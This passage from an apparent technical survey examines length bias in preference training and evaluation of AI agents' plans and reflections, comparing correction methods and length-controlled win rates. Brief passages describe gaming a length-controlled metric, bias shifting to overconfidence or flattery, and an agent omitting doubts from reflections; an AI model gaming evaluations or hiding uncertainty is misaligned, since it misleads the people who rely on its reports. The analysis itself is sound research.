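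These percentages do not apply to length. Zhang and colleagues had removed the other lists, so nothing in the data contradicted the added pairs. But almost every pair differs in length, and the unbiased pairs weaken the effect of the biased ones. Suppose 1% of raters always pick the longer plan and the rest are indifferent. In pairs that differ by 100 tokens, the longer plan then wins 50.5% of the time, so $\lambda$ is about 0.0002. With the earlier values for the other quantities, the average plan grows by 20 tokens instead of 200. A small share of biased labels still affects length, but much less than it affects a format that is otherwise absent from the data.

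The same study compared offline and online training with a biased reward model. Offline DPO labels one batch of the model's answers and trains on it. Online methods keep generating and scoring new answers as the model changes. Online DPO amplified the preference for bold type and lists considerably more than offline DPO. After one round with 20,000 prompts, the online model was already about as biased as the offline model trained with 60,000. Zhang and colleagues explain that adding formatting is easier than improving the content, and that online training repeatedly rewards the easier change. Adding words is easy too, so the same should hold for length, though they did not test it.

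### What changes when the text belongs to an agent

An agent writes a message at every step instead of a single answer, so the added length accumulates over a run. Suppose a run has 20 messages whose lengths vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 30 tokens. With $\lambda = 0.002$ and $\beta = 0.1$ as before, each message grows by $0.002 \times 900 / 0.1 = 18$ tokens, so the run grows by 360 tokens.

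The growth is much larger if an agent that is wordy at one step tends to be wordy at all of them. In the extreme case, where all 20 lengths rise and fall together, the standard deviation of the total is 600 tokens and the predicted growth is 7,200. Real runs should fall between the two cases. These figures are too high, because raters surely give each token less weight in a run of several thousand tokens than in a short plan. But they show that variation between whole runs can matter more than variation within a single message.

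The sum in DPO's loss also grows with length. *PGPO* trains on a plan together with everything the agent does afterwards, so the score adds up over both. Suppose two runs begin with plans of 200 tokens and continue for 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. With a log-ratio of 0.01 per token and β = 0.1, the runs score 1.2 and 3.2, and each plan contributes only 0.2. The difference of 2 comes entirely from what follows the plans, and it implies an 88% chance that a rater would choose the longer run. In practice the log-ratio varies from token to token, but a run's length could still outweigh its plan in the score.

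A plan also stays in the agent's context, the text that the model reads before writing each new message. Over 20 messages, 200 surplus tokens in the plan add 4,000 tokens to process. The surplus text could also affect what the agent writes, since language models tend to continue in the style of the text they have read. An agent with an 11-step plan might report on every step, including the empty ones, and a padded reflection in memory could lead to more padded reflections. These effects are plausible, but none of the studies discussed here measures them.

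Judging each step separately may not remove length bias. *CoLD* (2025) examined process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution to a maths problem. When another model reworded the steps at greater length without changing their meaning, the scores consistently rose. A model with the same bias would reward padding at every step if it were used to train agents. Agent actions differ from maths steps, though, so a developer would need to test for the bias again.

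### What training runs on agents report

No published study appears to have trained an agent on people's judgements of its plans or reflections and reported their lengths before and after training. The closest studies use other training signals or make other comparisons.

Two of the papers, *MPO* (2025) and *From Coarse to Fine*, apply DPO to plans. Both label their pairs by task reward, so no rater's preference for length enters the labels. But *From Coarse to Fine* warns that DPO can lengthen outputs even when the data are balanced, and it adds a loss term that makes the model imitate the chosen plans. This is a sensible precaution, but the warning rests on experiments by Liu and colleagues on ordinary answers, so it isn't evidence that plans grew longer. Many of the pairs also deliberately differ in how many levels of detail the plans contain, so a change in length after training could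 mean that the model had learned how much detail a task needs.

In *PlanPO*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) trained agents on AlfWorld's household tasks, using only success or failure as the basic reward. With ordinary GRPO, the method that Bensal and colleagues used for reflections, agents averaged 26.1 turns and 95.1 tokens per response. With a variant that favours shorter successful runs, they averaged 13.8 turns and 56.3 tokens per response. Multiplying these averages gives about 2,480 tokens per run for ordinary GRPO and 780 for the variant.

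This comparison of two training methods does not show that GRPO made the agents more verbose than they were at the start. Some of the gap in turns may come from failed tasks, which can run to the 50-turn limit. The smaller of the two models failed on 27% of tasks when trained with GRPO and 9% when trained with the variant. But failures don't explain the gap in tokens per response as easily. Ordinary GRPO gives a direct success and a roundabout one the same reward, so it does little to discourage surplus text, even when no rater favours it.

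In the formula given in *λ-GRPO* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), GRPO divides each response's contribution to the loss by its length, so a 400-token response has the same total weight as a 200-token one and half the weight per token. This seems to conflict with the paper's claim that GRPO is biased because long responses contribute too much to training. The division weakens the reward for each token of a long success and equally weakens the penalty for each token of a long failure, so an agent that fails often could drift towards long failures. DAPO, a related method, gives every token equal weight, so the 400-token response counts twice as much in total as the 200-token one. Whether either method lengthens an agent's text depends on how length and success are related in its runs.

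For reflections, the only evidence is the single pair of examples from Bensal and colleagues, in which the trained model wrote the shorter text.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's research plans to the original model's in 70% of their annotations. The training rewarded plans for meeting the items on a checklist. When the experts scored plans against the checklist themselves, they tended to give credit for any item that a plan addressed, even imperfectly, which favours plans that mention more things. In *Idea2Plan* (2025), which also scores research plans by coverage, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote longer plans when allowed to and received higher scores. Extra length could explain part of the 70% win rate, but we can't tell how much from the preference alone, and a research plan that covers more may be more useful.

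Training on people's choices between plans might even make plans shorter. In Planorama, an extra step lowered a plan's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 44%, which is a weight of −0.24 per step. If a model's plans vary by about one step and $\beta$ is 0.1, the formula predicts a change of $-0.24 \times 1 / 0.1 = -2.4$ steps, when a typical plan in that study had only three. Training would surely stop short of that, because raters would reject a plan with no steps. But a mild preference for brevity could still remove steps that an agent needs.

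## Training objectives that correct for length

Developers can correct for length by penalising it in the reward, by changing how the loss counts tokens, or by changing the preference pairs. Each approach can shorten a model's outputs, but most cannot distinguish padding from useful detail. A strong correction can also make a model too terse or encourage another fault. Most tests used chatbot answers, and the only method here designed for agents does not correct the length of an opening plan.

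### A penalty for each token

Park and colleagues subtract a penalty $\alpha$ from the reward for every token and then derive the DPO loss again. Later papers call the method R-DPO. In the earlier formula for the best balance between reward and drift, the penalty replaces $r$ with $r - \alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$. Solving that formula for $r$ gives

$$r(x,y) = s(y) + \alpha|y| + \beta \log Z(x)$$

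where $s$ is DPO's score and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

In the Bradley–Terry model, $Z(x)$ cancels because both texts answer the same prompt. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

The plus sign follows from the derivation and matches the published loss, though it may look wrong in a method that penalises length. The $\alpha$ term accounts for the part of a rater's choice that comes from length, so the scores only have to account for the rest. If 60% of raters choose Plan B, which has 200 surplus tokens, and $\alpha$ is 0.002, the term is 0.4. That alone implies a 60% vote for Plan B, so training doesn't push either plan's score above the other's. With a minus sign, Plan B's score would have to be 0.8 higher than the other plan's to produce the same vote, and plans would grow even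 faster.

In the earlier calculation of how far training moves the average length, the penalty simply reduces $\lambda$:

$$\text{change in mean length} = \frac{(\lambda - \alpha)\,\sigma_\ell^2}{\beta}$$

With $\lambda = 0.002$, $\sigma_\ell = 100$ and $\beta = 0.1$, plans grow by 200 tokens without a penalty. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.002 cancels the growth. Setting it to 0.003 shortens the average plan from 200 tokens to 100, half the length of Plan A. A small error in $\alpha$ can therefore distort plan length as much as a small bias in the labels. The penalty is also the same whatever the reason raters liked the longer plans. If each token adds real value $\gamma$, cancelling all the growth means setting $\alpha$ to $\gamma + \lambda$, which removes useful detail along with the padding.

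The formula is a poor guide to choosing $\alpha$. Applied to the length gaps in the labels, it gives about 0.0007 for the HH dialogues and 0.014 for the TL;DR summaries. Park and colleagues used 0.01 and 0.05 respectively when they compared lengths, and the models' outputs still got slightly longer. Either the growth has causes other than the labels, or the estimates of $\lambda$ are too low. The estimates may well be too low, because two answers to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths, so a small gap between them implies a stronger preference for length.

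With GPT-4 as judge, the length penalty shortened outputs considerably at the same $\beta$, without a statistically significant change in win rate. A better test compares models whose outputs are equally long. Park and colleagues shortened outputs either by raising $\beta$ to 0.5, which keeps the model close to where it started, or by adding the penalty at a lower $\beta$. At equal lengths, the penalised models had win rates nearly 20% higher on HH and nearly 15% higher on TL;DR. On HH, a penalised model's win rate also kept rising through two epochs, whereas ordinary DPO's peaked early.

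### Changing how the loss counts tokens

The other objectives leave out the explicit penalty and change the sum over tokens in DPO's score. SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, replaces the sum with an average and drops the reference model:

$$s_{\text{SimPO}}(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The loss scores each text by its average log-probability per token and requires the chosen text to lead by a fixed margin. Averaging stops a plan from getting a larger score just for having more tokens, but it favours text that is easy to predict. Suppose Plan A and Plan B contain the same four steps, which average −0.5 per token, and Plan B adds an equal number of tokens in stock phrases, which average −0.2. Plan B's overall average is then −0.35, so its padding gives it a higher score than Plan A.

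SimPO can also make answers too short. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia on HH, DPO's answers averaged 250 tokens and SimPO's averaged 15. The SimPO model replied "Sure!" to a request for which the dataset's preferred answer was "I'll give you the links". GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the starting model's 79% of the time. On TL;DR, SimPO's summaries left out necessary content and were sometimes ungrammatical, and GPT-4 preferred them only 33% of the time.

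SamPO, Lu and colleagues' method, changes the loss and removed 30% of DPO's growth in length in the TÜLU 2 experiment described earlier. If the chosen text has $T_w$ tokens and the rejected one has $T_l$, SamPO picks $T_m = \min(T_w, T_l)$ tokens at random from each and adds up only those tokens' log-ratios. With a log-ratio of 0.01 per token and $\beta = 0.1$, Plan A and Plan B both score 0.2 under SamPO, but 0.2 and 0.4 under DPO.

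SamPO's results on length are mixed. On HH, its answers averaged 113 tokens against DPO's 250, with a higher win rate. On TL;DR, its summaries were longer than DPO's, at 70 tokens against 54. Lu and colleagues also had 30 annotators mark answers from a 72-billion-parameter model as acceptable or incorrect. The annotators accepted 78.2% of answers after SamPO and 72.0% after DPO, with the largest gain in logical reasoning. This suggests that the answers were better, but the marks don't measure whether people found them padded. SamPO also doesn't correct the labels, so if raters choose longer plans, the model can still learn that preference even though training compares equal numbers of tokens.

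Liu and colleagues keep every token in LD-DPO but give less weight to those beyond the length of the shorter text. If the shorter text has $\ell_p$ tokens, the log-probability in the score becomes

$$\log \hat{\pi}(y \mid x) = \sum_{t \le \ell_p} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \kappa \sum_{t > \ell_p} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Setting $\kappa$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores the surplus tokens. At 0.5, Plan B's score in the same example falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

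On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general requests, LD-DPO's answers were 8% to 38% shorter than DPO's across six models. LD-DPO also had the best length-controlled win rate for every model. The best $\kappa$ was 0.3 for the chat version of Llama 2 13B, 0.5 for Llama 3 8B and 0.6 for Qwen2 7B, so a developer has to tune it for each model. With Llama 3, lowering $\kappa$ below 0.5 made the answers worse and hardly any shorter.

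One result fits poorly with Liu and colleagues' explanation that verbosity comes mostly from pairs where the chosen text is longer. Down-weighting surplus tokens shortened Llama 3's answers by 41 tokens when applied only to chosen texts and by 42 when applied only to rejected texts. Long rejected texts therefore seem to contribute just as much to verbosity, even though DPO trains the model to make them less likely, which should shorten its answers.

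LD-DPO works less well for plans because it identifies surplus text by position. In Plan B, it could reduce the weight of the step that sends the traveller the new confirmation if that step comes after the first 200 tokens, while empty steps near the start keep their full weight.

### A test on human labels

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) compared several corrections on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people made 30,847 choices between answers. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, people chose the longer one 73% of the time. The table shows the paper's results alongside those from the two earlier studies, which used GPT-4's labels.

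| Average output in tokens | Start | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO | BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TÜLU 2 13B (Lu and colleagues) | 262 | 372 | 250 | 336 | 339 | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (Liu and colleagues) | 326 | 393 | 318 | 374 | 368 | 308 | – |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B (Ferrara and colleagues) | 289 | 385 | 311 | – | 421 | – | 341 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Ferrara and colleagues) | 310 | 378 | 317 | – | 383 | – | 344 |

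On MultiPref, R-DPO removed 77% of the tokens that DPO had added to the smaller model's answers and 89% of those it had added to the larger model's. SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's, clearly so for the smaller model but within the noise for the larger one. A likely reason is that SamPO does not correct the labels, which strongly favour longer answers.

To test whether a correction went too far, which token counts do not show, Ferrara and colleagues checked how well each model's scores predicted people's choices in new pairs of answers. A model that has learned people's preference for longer answers should predict better when the two answers differ greatly in length. With DPO, the smaller model predicted 13 percentage points better on such pairs and the larger model 9 points better. With R-DPO, both models predicted about 4 points worse, which means their scores had begun to favour shorter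 answers.

The reversal was about a third the size of DPO's original tilt, and R-DPO's answers were still longer than the starting model's. A model's scores can evidently favour short texts while its own answers stay long, so developers need to check both. Strengthening the penalty by raising $\alpha$ from 0.005 to 0.02 did serious damage. The smaller model's answers shrank to 138 tokens, and its scores agreed with people on only 29% of pairs with a large difference in length, compared with 27% for always picking the shorter answer.

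Ferrara and colleagues' own method, BA-DPO, learns the size of the correction during training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BA-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l) + \theta_k(\delta_w - \delta_l)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 for a text with a declared attribute, such as being much longer than its rival, and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_k$ is rater $k$'s bias towards that attribute. The loss has the same form as R-DPO's, but with a learned bias instead of the fixed penalty. It also works with a single $\theta$ for all raters, so it doesn't require rater identities.

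BA-DPO removed 45% to 51% of the added tokens and most of the gap in prediction for the smaller model, but only about half or more of that gap for the larger one. These results do not show that half of people's preference for length is bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the choices cannot determine the shared bias, because a higher $\theta$ and a lower reward for length predict the same votes, as in the earlier problem of separating $\lambda$ from $\gamma$.

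How much bias is removed depends partly on how fast the model and $\theta$ learn. In a test with artificial preferences for certain names, quadrupling the model's learning rate reduced the share of one bias that was removed from 93% to 72%. It is also unclear whether the shorter answers on MultiPref were as good, because the model that judged their quality ranked the larger model's versions in order of length.

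### Correcting the preference pairs

A developer can instead balance the pairs so that the longer text wins half the time, and then use ordinary DPO. If the longer plan wins 60 of 100 pairs, discarding 20 of those wins at random leaves 40 on each side. Keeping two thirds of the longer plan's wins lowers its log-odds of winning by $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ in every pair. This balancing is the same as fixing BA-DPO's $\theta$ at 0.41, with "longer" as the attribute, but it discards a fifth of the data. It also treats justified preferences for the longer text as bias.

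Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, create training pairs that vary length and content separately. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a shorter answer B. The method rewrites the answers at other lengths without changing their meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler and repeated sentences. If more than half of these rewrites reverse the model's preference, the method treats the original preference as biased and adds a training pair in which B beats a version of A cut to B's length. It also adds pairs in which an answer beats a version of equal length with worse content, such as missing or altered facts.

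Kim and colleagues report that this reduced length bias in the reward model and made the outputs of the model trained with it more concise. Unlike a penalty, this approach can reveal $\lambda$ without $\gamma$, because any preference between two texts with the same content must come from length. Making sure that the content is the same is difficult, and Kim and colleagues use an automatic classifier to check it. If shortening A drops a detail that mattered, the new pair teaches the reward model that the detail was worthless.

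Plans allow a stronger check because a developer can run both versions. Plans A and B differ only in padding. If an agent rebooks the flight equally often with each, the developer can include the pair in the training data twice, with each plan chosen once. The DPO loss for the two copies together is lowest when the plans have equal scores. If Plan B's generic checks help, the agent should rebook the flight more often with Plan B, and the developer can keep it as the chosen plan.

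Truncating the longer text to the length of the shorter is simpler but cruder. Apart from the end-of-text token, it gives the same loss as LD-DPO with $\kappa = 0$, which performed worse than $\kappa = 0.5$ on Llama 3. Cutting Plan B at 200 tokens could also remove the step that made a rater choose it, and the remaining text would still be labelled as preferred.

### Whether the pressure moves elsewhere

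Correcting one bias may lead a model to exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by training Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and a reward model. They subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token and compared two penalty strengths with no penalty, using four runs for each setting. The table shows the results without a penalty and with the stronger one.

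| Measure | No penalty | Stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than an incorrect one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty seems to have caused the harm. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure moved from length to confidence, which is plausible because hedging takes words and reward models tend to favour confident answers.

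However, stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and the experiment does not show that one caused the other. The shorter answers may also have left the model less room to recall or work out a fact. Either way, someone looking only at answer length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success.

A related shift toward formatting appeared in Ferrara and colleagues' test on MultiPref, but it was clear only when the length penalty was strong enough to ruin the answers. With $\alpha$ at 0.02, R-DPO raised the share of answers with markdown formatting to 70%, compared with 62% for DPO. At 0.005, the change was too small to distinguish from noise.

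A penalty on length could also encourage flattery, because replies that agree with the user can be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and prompt. However, the researchers' own training runs showed no significant increase in flattery.

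One paper proves that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects. A reward model that passes these tests can still lead to different outcomes, depending on which model a developer trains with it. The paper recommends sampling outputs from the trained model itself, using at least two different starting models, and measuring length, confidence and flattery together. None of the 30 published works it surveyed reported enough to rule out a shift in bias.

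A token penalty might lead an agent to cut conditions and checks from its plans instead of padding. It could shorten "take the earliest flight if it has a free seat at no extra charge" to "take the earliest flight". The agent could also leave out of a reflection its doubts about the cause of a failure, which would make a false diagnosis harder for a rater to notice.

### Normalising an agent's turns

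Shi and colleagues designed DMPO for agents that act over many turns. As they showed, extending the DPO derivation to whole trajectories leaves a constant that appears more often in the longer one. DMPO divides each trajectory's total by the sum of its discount weights, so the constant appears equally in both and cancels. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\phi(t,T_w)\,s_t^w - \sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\phi(t,T_l)\,s_t^l\right), \qquad \phi(t,T) = \frac{\rho^t(1-\rho^{T-t})}{1-\rho^T}$$

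$T_w$ and $T_l$ are now numbers of turns, and $s_t$ is the DPO score of what the agent writes at turn $t$. The discount factor $\rho$, between 0 and 1, gives later turns less weight.

The weights reduce the effect of a trajectory's length without removing it. With $\rho = 0.9$, they add up to 2.8 for a trajectory of 5 turns and 7.2 for one of 20. The longer trajectory therefore counts about 2.6 times as much, compared with four times under ordinary DPO.

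DMPO's weights also affect plans and reflections very differently. The opening turn always has a weight of 1, and its score still adds up every token, so DMPO does not correct for padding in a plan written there. The last of 20 turns has a weight of about 0.015, so training on the whole trajectory will barely change how the agent writes a reflection at the end of a failed attempt.

Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on shopping, household tasks and simulated science experiments. The chosen trajectories came from experts. The rejected ones came from the model and included some with repeated actions or meaningless words. Average reward was higher with DMPO than with DPO in eight of ten comparisons, but by no more than 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest difference was 0.041 in DPO's favour, on household tasks.

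The gain was clearer when the rejected trajectories were long. On the science tasks, DPO's performance fell quickly as these trajectories grew longer, while DMPO's held up. Shi and colleagues attribute this to length normalisation, but the discount factor also reduces the weight of late turns, where a failing agent may repeat itself most. No rater chose the trajectories, so the tests did not involve rater bias. They also measured task reward, not whether the agents wrote less.

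### What to correct in plans and reflections

DMPO is the only method above whose developers tested it on agents. R-DPO, SimPO, SamPO, LD-DPO and BA-DPO were tested on chatbot answers or summaries, so applying them to rated plans or reflections would be an extrapolation.

A developer should first measure whether raters favour longer or shorter outputs. In Planorama, an extra step made people less likely to choose a plan, with a weight of about −0.24. A penalty on steps would strengthen that bias, and cancelling it with R-DPO would take a bonus of about 0.24 per step. BA-DPO could learn a negative $\theta$ from such choices, but with R-DPO someone has to set the correct sign.

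The effect of a length penalty also depends on the unit it counts. A penalty on tokens could shorten the wording of Plan B but leave its 11 steps, which would still be tedious to follow. A penalty on steps could make the agent merge "search for flights" and "book one" into a single step, and in the system that He and colleagues studied, merging steps could lose an action. Counting turns suits a record of actions better than a plan, since an agent can write a plan of any length in one turn.

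BA-DPO can correct for tokens and steps together if the developer declares both. Declaring only one may not be enough. In the test with names, which had two planted biases, declaring one removed only 28% of that bias and almost none of the other. Any length count should exclude tool results, because the agent did not write them.

The developer must also choose whether to correct for the length of each message or of the whole trajectory. An agent can defeat a correction based on average message length by adding short, empty messages. If a run has 20 messages of 100 tokens each, adding 20 messages of 20 tokens lowers the average from 100 to 60 but raises the total from 2,000 to 2,400. A penalty on the total prevents this, but it also discourages necessary long runs, such as one that rechecks seat availability after a delay.

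The token-counting methods have their own problems with whole trajectories. In the earlier example, the two runs have 200-token plans followed by 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. SamPO would use all 1,200 tokens of the shorter run and sample 1,200 of the 3,200 in the longer one, so it would count all 200 tokens of the shorter run's plan but only about 75 of the longer run's. LD-DPO would keep both plans at full weight, but reduce the weight of a reflection at the end of the longer run.

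If raters judged the plans or reflections separately, training on those texts alone is simpler, with the task and any earlier attempt as the prompt. The correction then applies to the text the raters judged, and the length of the rest of the run doesn't affect the score.

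## Scoring plans and reflections with length held equal

When preference training makes an agent's plans both better and longer, the win rate alone cannot show how much of the gain comes from length. Evaluators often use the length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result at equal length. This estimate is accurate only if it assumes the right effect of length, which differs between judges. Evaluators can measure that effect more directly by padding texts or by comparing texts of equal length. Researchers developed these methods on chatbot answers and maths solutions, not on plans or reflections.

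### How a length-controlled win rate works

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected the win rates of a benchmark in which models answer 805 requests. A model judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

$$P(m \succ b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{a_m - a_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\text{sd}(\ell_m - \ell_b)}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(u_m - u_b)\,d_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

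Here $m$ is the model under test, $b$ is the baseline, and $a$ is a model's general strength. The lengths of the two answers are $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, and $\phi$ is the weight of length. The function tanh levels off, so a length lead of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two as 0.96 and three as 0.995. The last term allows for the difficulty $d_x$ of request $x$, and $u$ is how much that difficulty affects a given model.

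The researchers computed the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all requests. As with an ordinary win rate, the baseline scores 50% against itself, and if one model scores 60% against another, the other scores 40%.

Suppose an agent's plans after preference training win 60% of comparisons with its old plans and are 200 tokens longer. For simplicity, suppose also that each extra token adds 0.002 to the log-odds of winning. The log-odds are $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$, of which length accounts for $200 \times 0.002 = 0.4$. The remaining 0.005 corresponds to a win rate of about 50%, so almost the whole gain came from length. This result depends heavily on the weight given to each token. At 0.001 per token the corrected win rate would be 55%, and at 0.003 it would be 45%.

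A regression can estimate the weight on length only if the difference in length varies. If the new plans were exactly 200 tokens longer on every task, the regression could not separate the effect of their quality from the effect of their length. Suppose instead that they are 100 tokens longer on half of the tasks, where they win 55% of the time, and 300 tokens longer on the other half, where they win 65%. The log-odds of winning rise by about 0.4 over 200 tokens, which gives the weight of 0.002 per token. But no pair in these data has equal lengths, so the corrected win rate of 50% is an extrapolation.

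Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. The baseline model's raw win rate rose from 22.9% when concise to 64.3% when detailed, while its corrected win rate rose from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction worked less well for a June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose raw win rate rose from 9.4% to 23.2% and whose corrected win rate rose from 21.6% to 33.8%. The gap shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2 points, although it was much smaller relative to the win rates. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, since a very concise answer can leave out something useful.

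On the March 2024 leaderboard, the correction moved the same version of GPT-4 up 20 places and a Mistral model trained with DPO down eight. The corrected ranking also agreed more closely with Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Nobody had corrected the Arena votes for length, so the closer match suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favoured longer answers more than the voters did, but it doesn't show that the correction removes the right amount of length bias.

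### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Voters on Chatbot Arena also favour longer answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control, which adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model behind the site's rankings. They are the differences between two answers in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. The length feature is relative:

$$z = \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

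Style control divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. A difference of 20 tokens gives 0.33 if the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 if they have 520 and 500. Plan B is 200 tokens longer than Plan A, which also gives 0.33. If both plans were 2,000 tokens longer, the same difference would give 0.04, and style control would correct for it far less. A fixed weight per token would correct equally in both cases, so the choice between the two methods matters for long plans.

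After normalising the features, LMSYS found a weight of 0.249 for length and no more than 0.031 for any other feature. If the features were scaled by their standard deviations, as is usual, a lead of one standard deviation in length alone gives a 56% chance of winning. The table shows how the correction changed the ranks of four models in August 2024.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
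|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Controlling for formatting moved Claude 3 Opus eight places in the ranking, while controlling for length moved it only two, even though length has by far the largest weight. Part of the formatting effect is due to length, since the weight of lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111 when the regression omits length. Even so, correcting only for length could miss much of the effect of numbered steps and headings, which are common in plans.

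In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to the controls. Length still had the largest weight, at 0.238. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also controls for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

The April 2025 comparison seems to be the latest one published, so it is unclear how much style control changes the ranks of the newest models. Arena still uses the underlying method. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena added terms in May 2026 for two more biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model wrote the earlier part of the conversation. In June 2026, Arena launched a separate leaderboard for agents that uses signals such as retries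 and user disapproval rather than votes alone.

### Objections to the correction

The correction removes credit for useful detail as well as for padding. If half of the weight of 0.002 in the plan example reflects steps that raters were right to value, the fair win rate is 55%, not 50%. LMSYS acknowledges that an answer that shows its reasoning may be both longer and better. The method still estimates how two models would compare at equal length, which is useful to a developer who can set the length of an agent's plans separately. It does not show whether longer plans are worth having, so the raw win rate should appear beside the corrected one.

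Both methods also assume that length has a stable effect, although the length people want depends on the request. AlpacaEval fits one weight per model for all 805 requests, and style control fits one for all models and voters. The tanh curve does allow for diminishing returns. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) is more flexible. It estimates the typical reward of texts of similar length and subtracts it, which raised the scores of 33 reward models on a standard benchmark by an average of 3.11 points. However, it still applies the same correction to two texts of the same length, whatever their tasks. A developer who compares plans for rebooking flights and for moving a company's data would need a separate estimate for each task.

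Developers can also game the correction. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The cut answers lost, but the regression attributed their losses to length and predicted wins at full length. The correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%.

To reduce this gaming, the researchers penalized large values of $\phi$, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model's weakness before attributing them to length. This lowered the gamed win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure, and barely affected models that had not gamed the metric. An agent could exploit the correction in the same way by writing a proper plan only for tasks it finds easy, though anyone who also looked at the raw win rate would notice.

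Two simpler corrections did not clearly do better than the regression. One averages the win rate over cases where the model's answer was longer and cases where it was shorter, and the truncation trick raised that score by 40.8 points. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The trick raised this second score by only 3.6 points, but the score was more sensitive than the regression to requests for concise or detailed answers.

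### The padding test

The padding test lengthens a text without changing whether it is correct, then checks whether the judge's choice changes. In the maths test by Fein and colleagues described earlier, Llama 3.1 8B wrote both the original answers and the padded versions. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Padded correct answer | Padded, after the fix |
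|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

DeBERTa did not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, so its 83.7% score reflects length rather than skill at maths. Padding lowered the scores of the other four by 7.5 to 25 points.

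To correct for length bias, the researchers compared a reward model's internal activations on padded and concise answers. They took the average difference as a direction that represents length, then removed the activations' component along that direction before the model computed its reward. This closed most of the gap for four of the five models, but the change was not significant for Skywork's Llama model.

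That Llama model also shows that a correlation between length and reward can be misleading. Its rewards rose with length on a broad set of answers, with a rank correlation of 0.267, but it penalised length in the padding test. A correction based on that correlation would have lowered the scores of long texts even though the model already penalised padding.

The test also has weaknesses. The rewrite prompt asked for more explanation and context, so the added text was not pure filler. A small model may also have introduced mistakes while tripling the length of a solution, and a reward model should penalise those mistakes.

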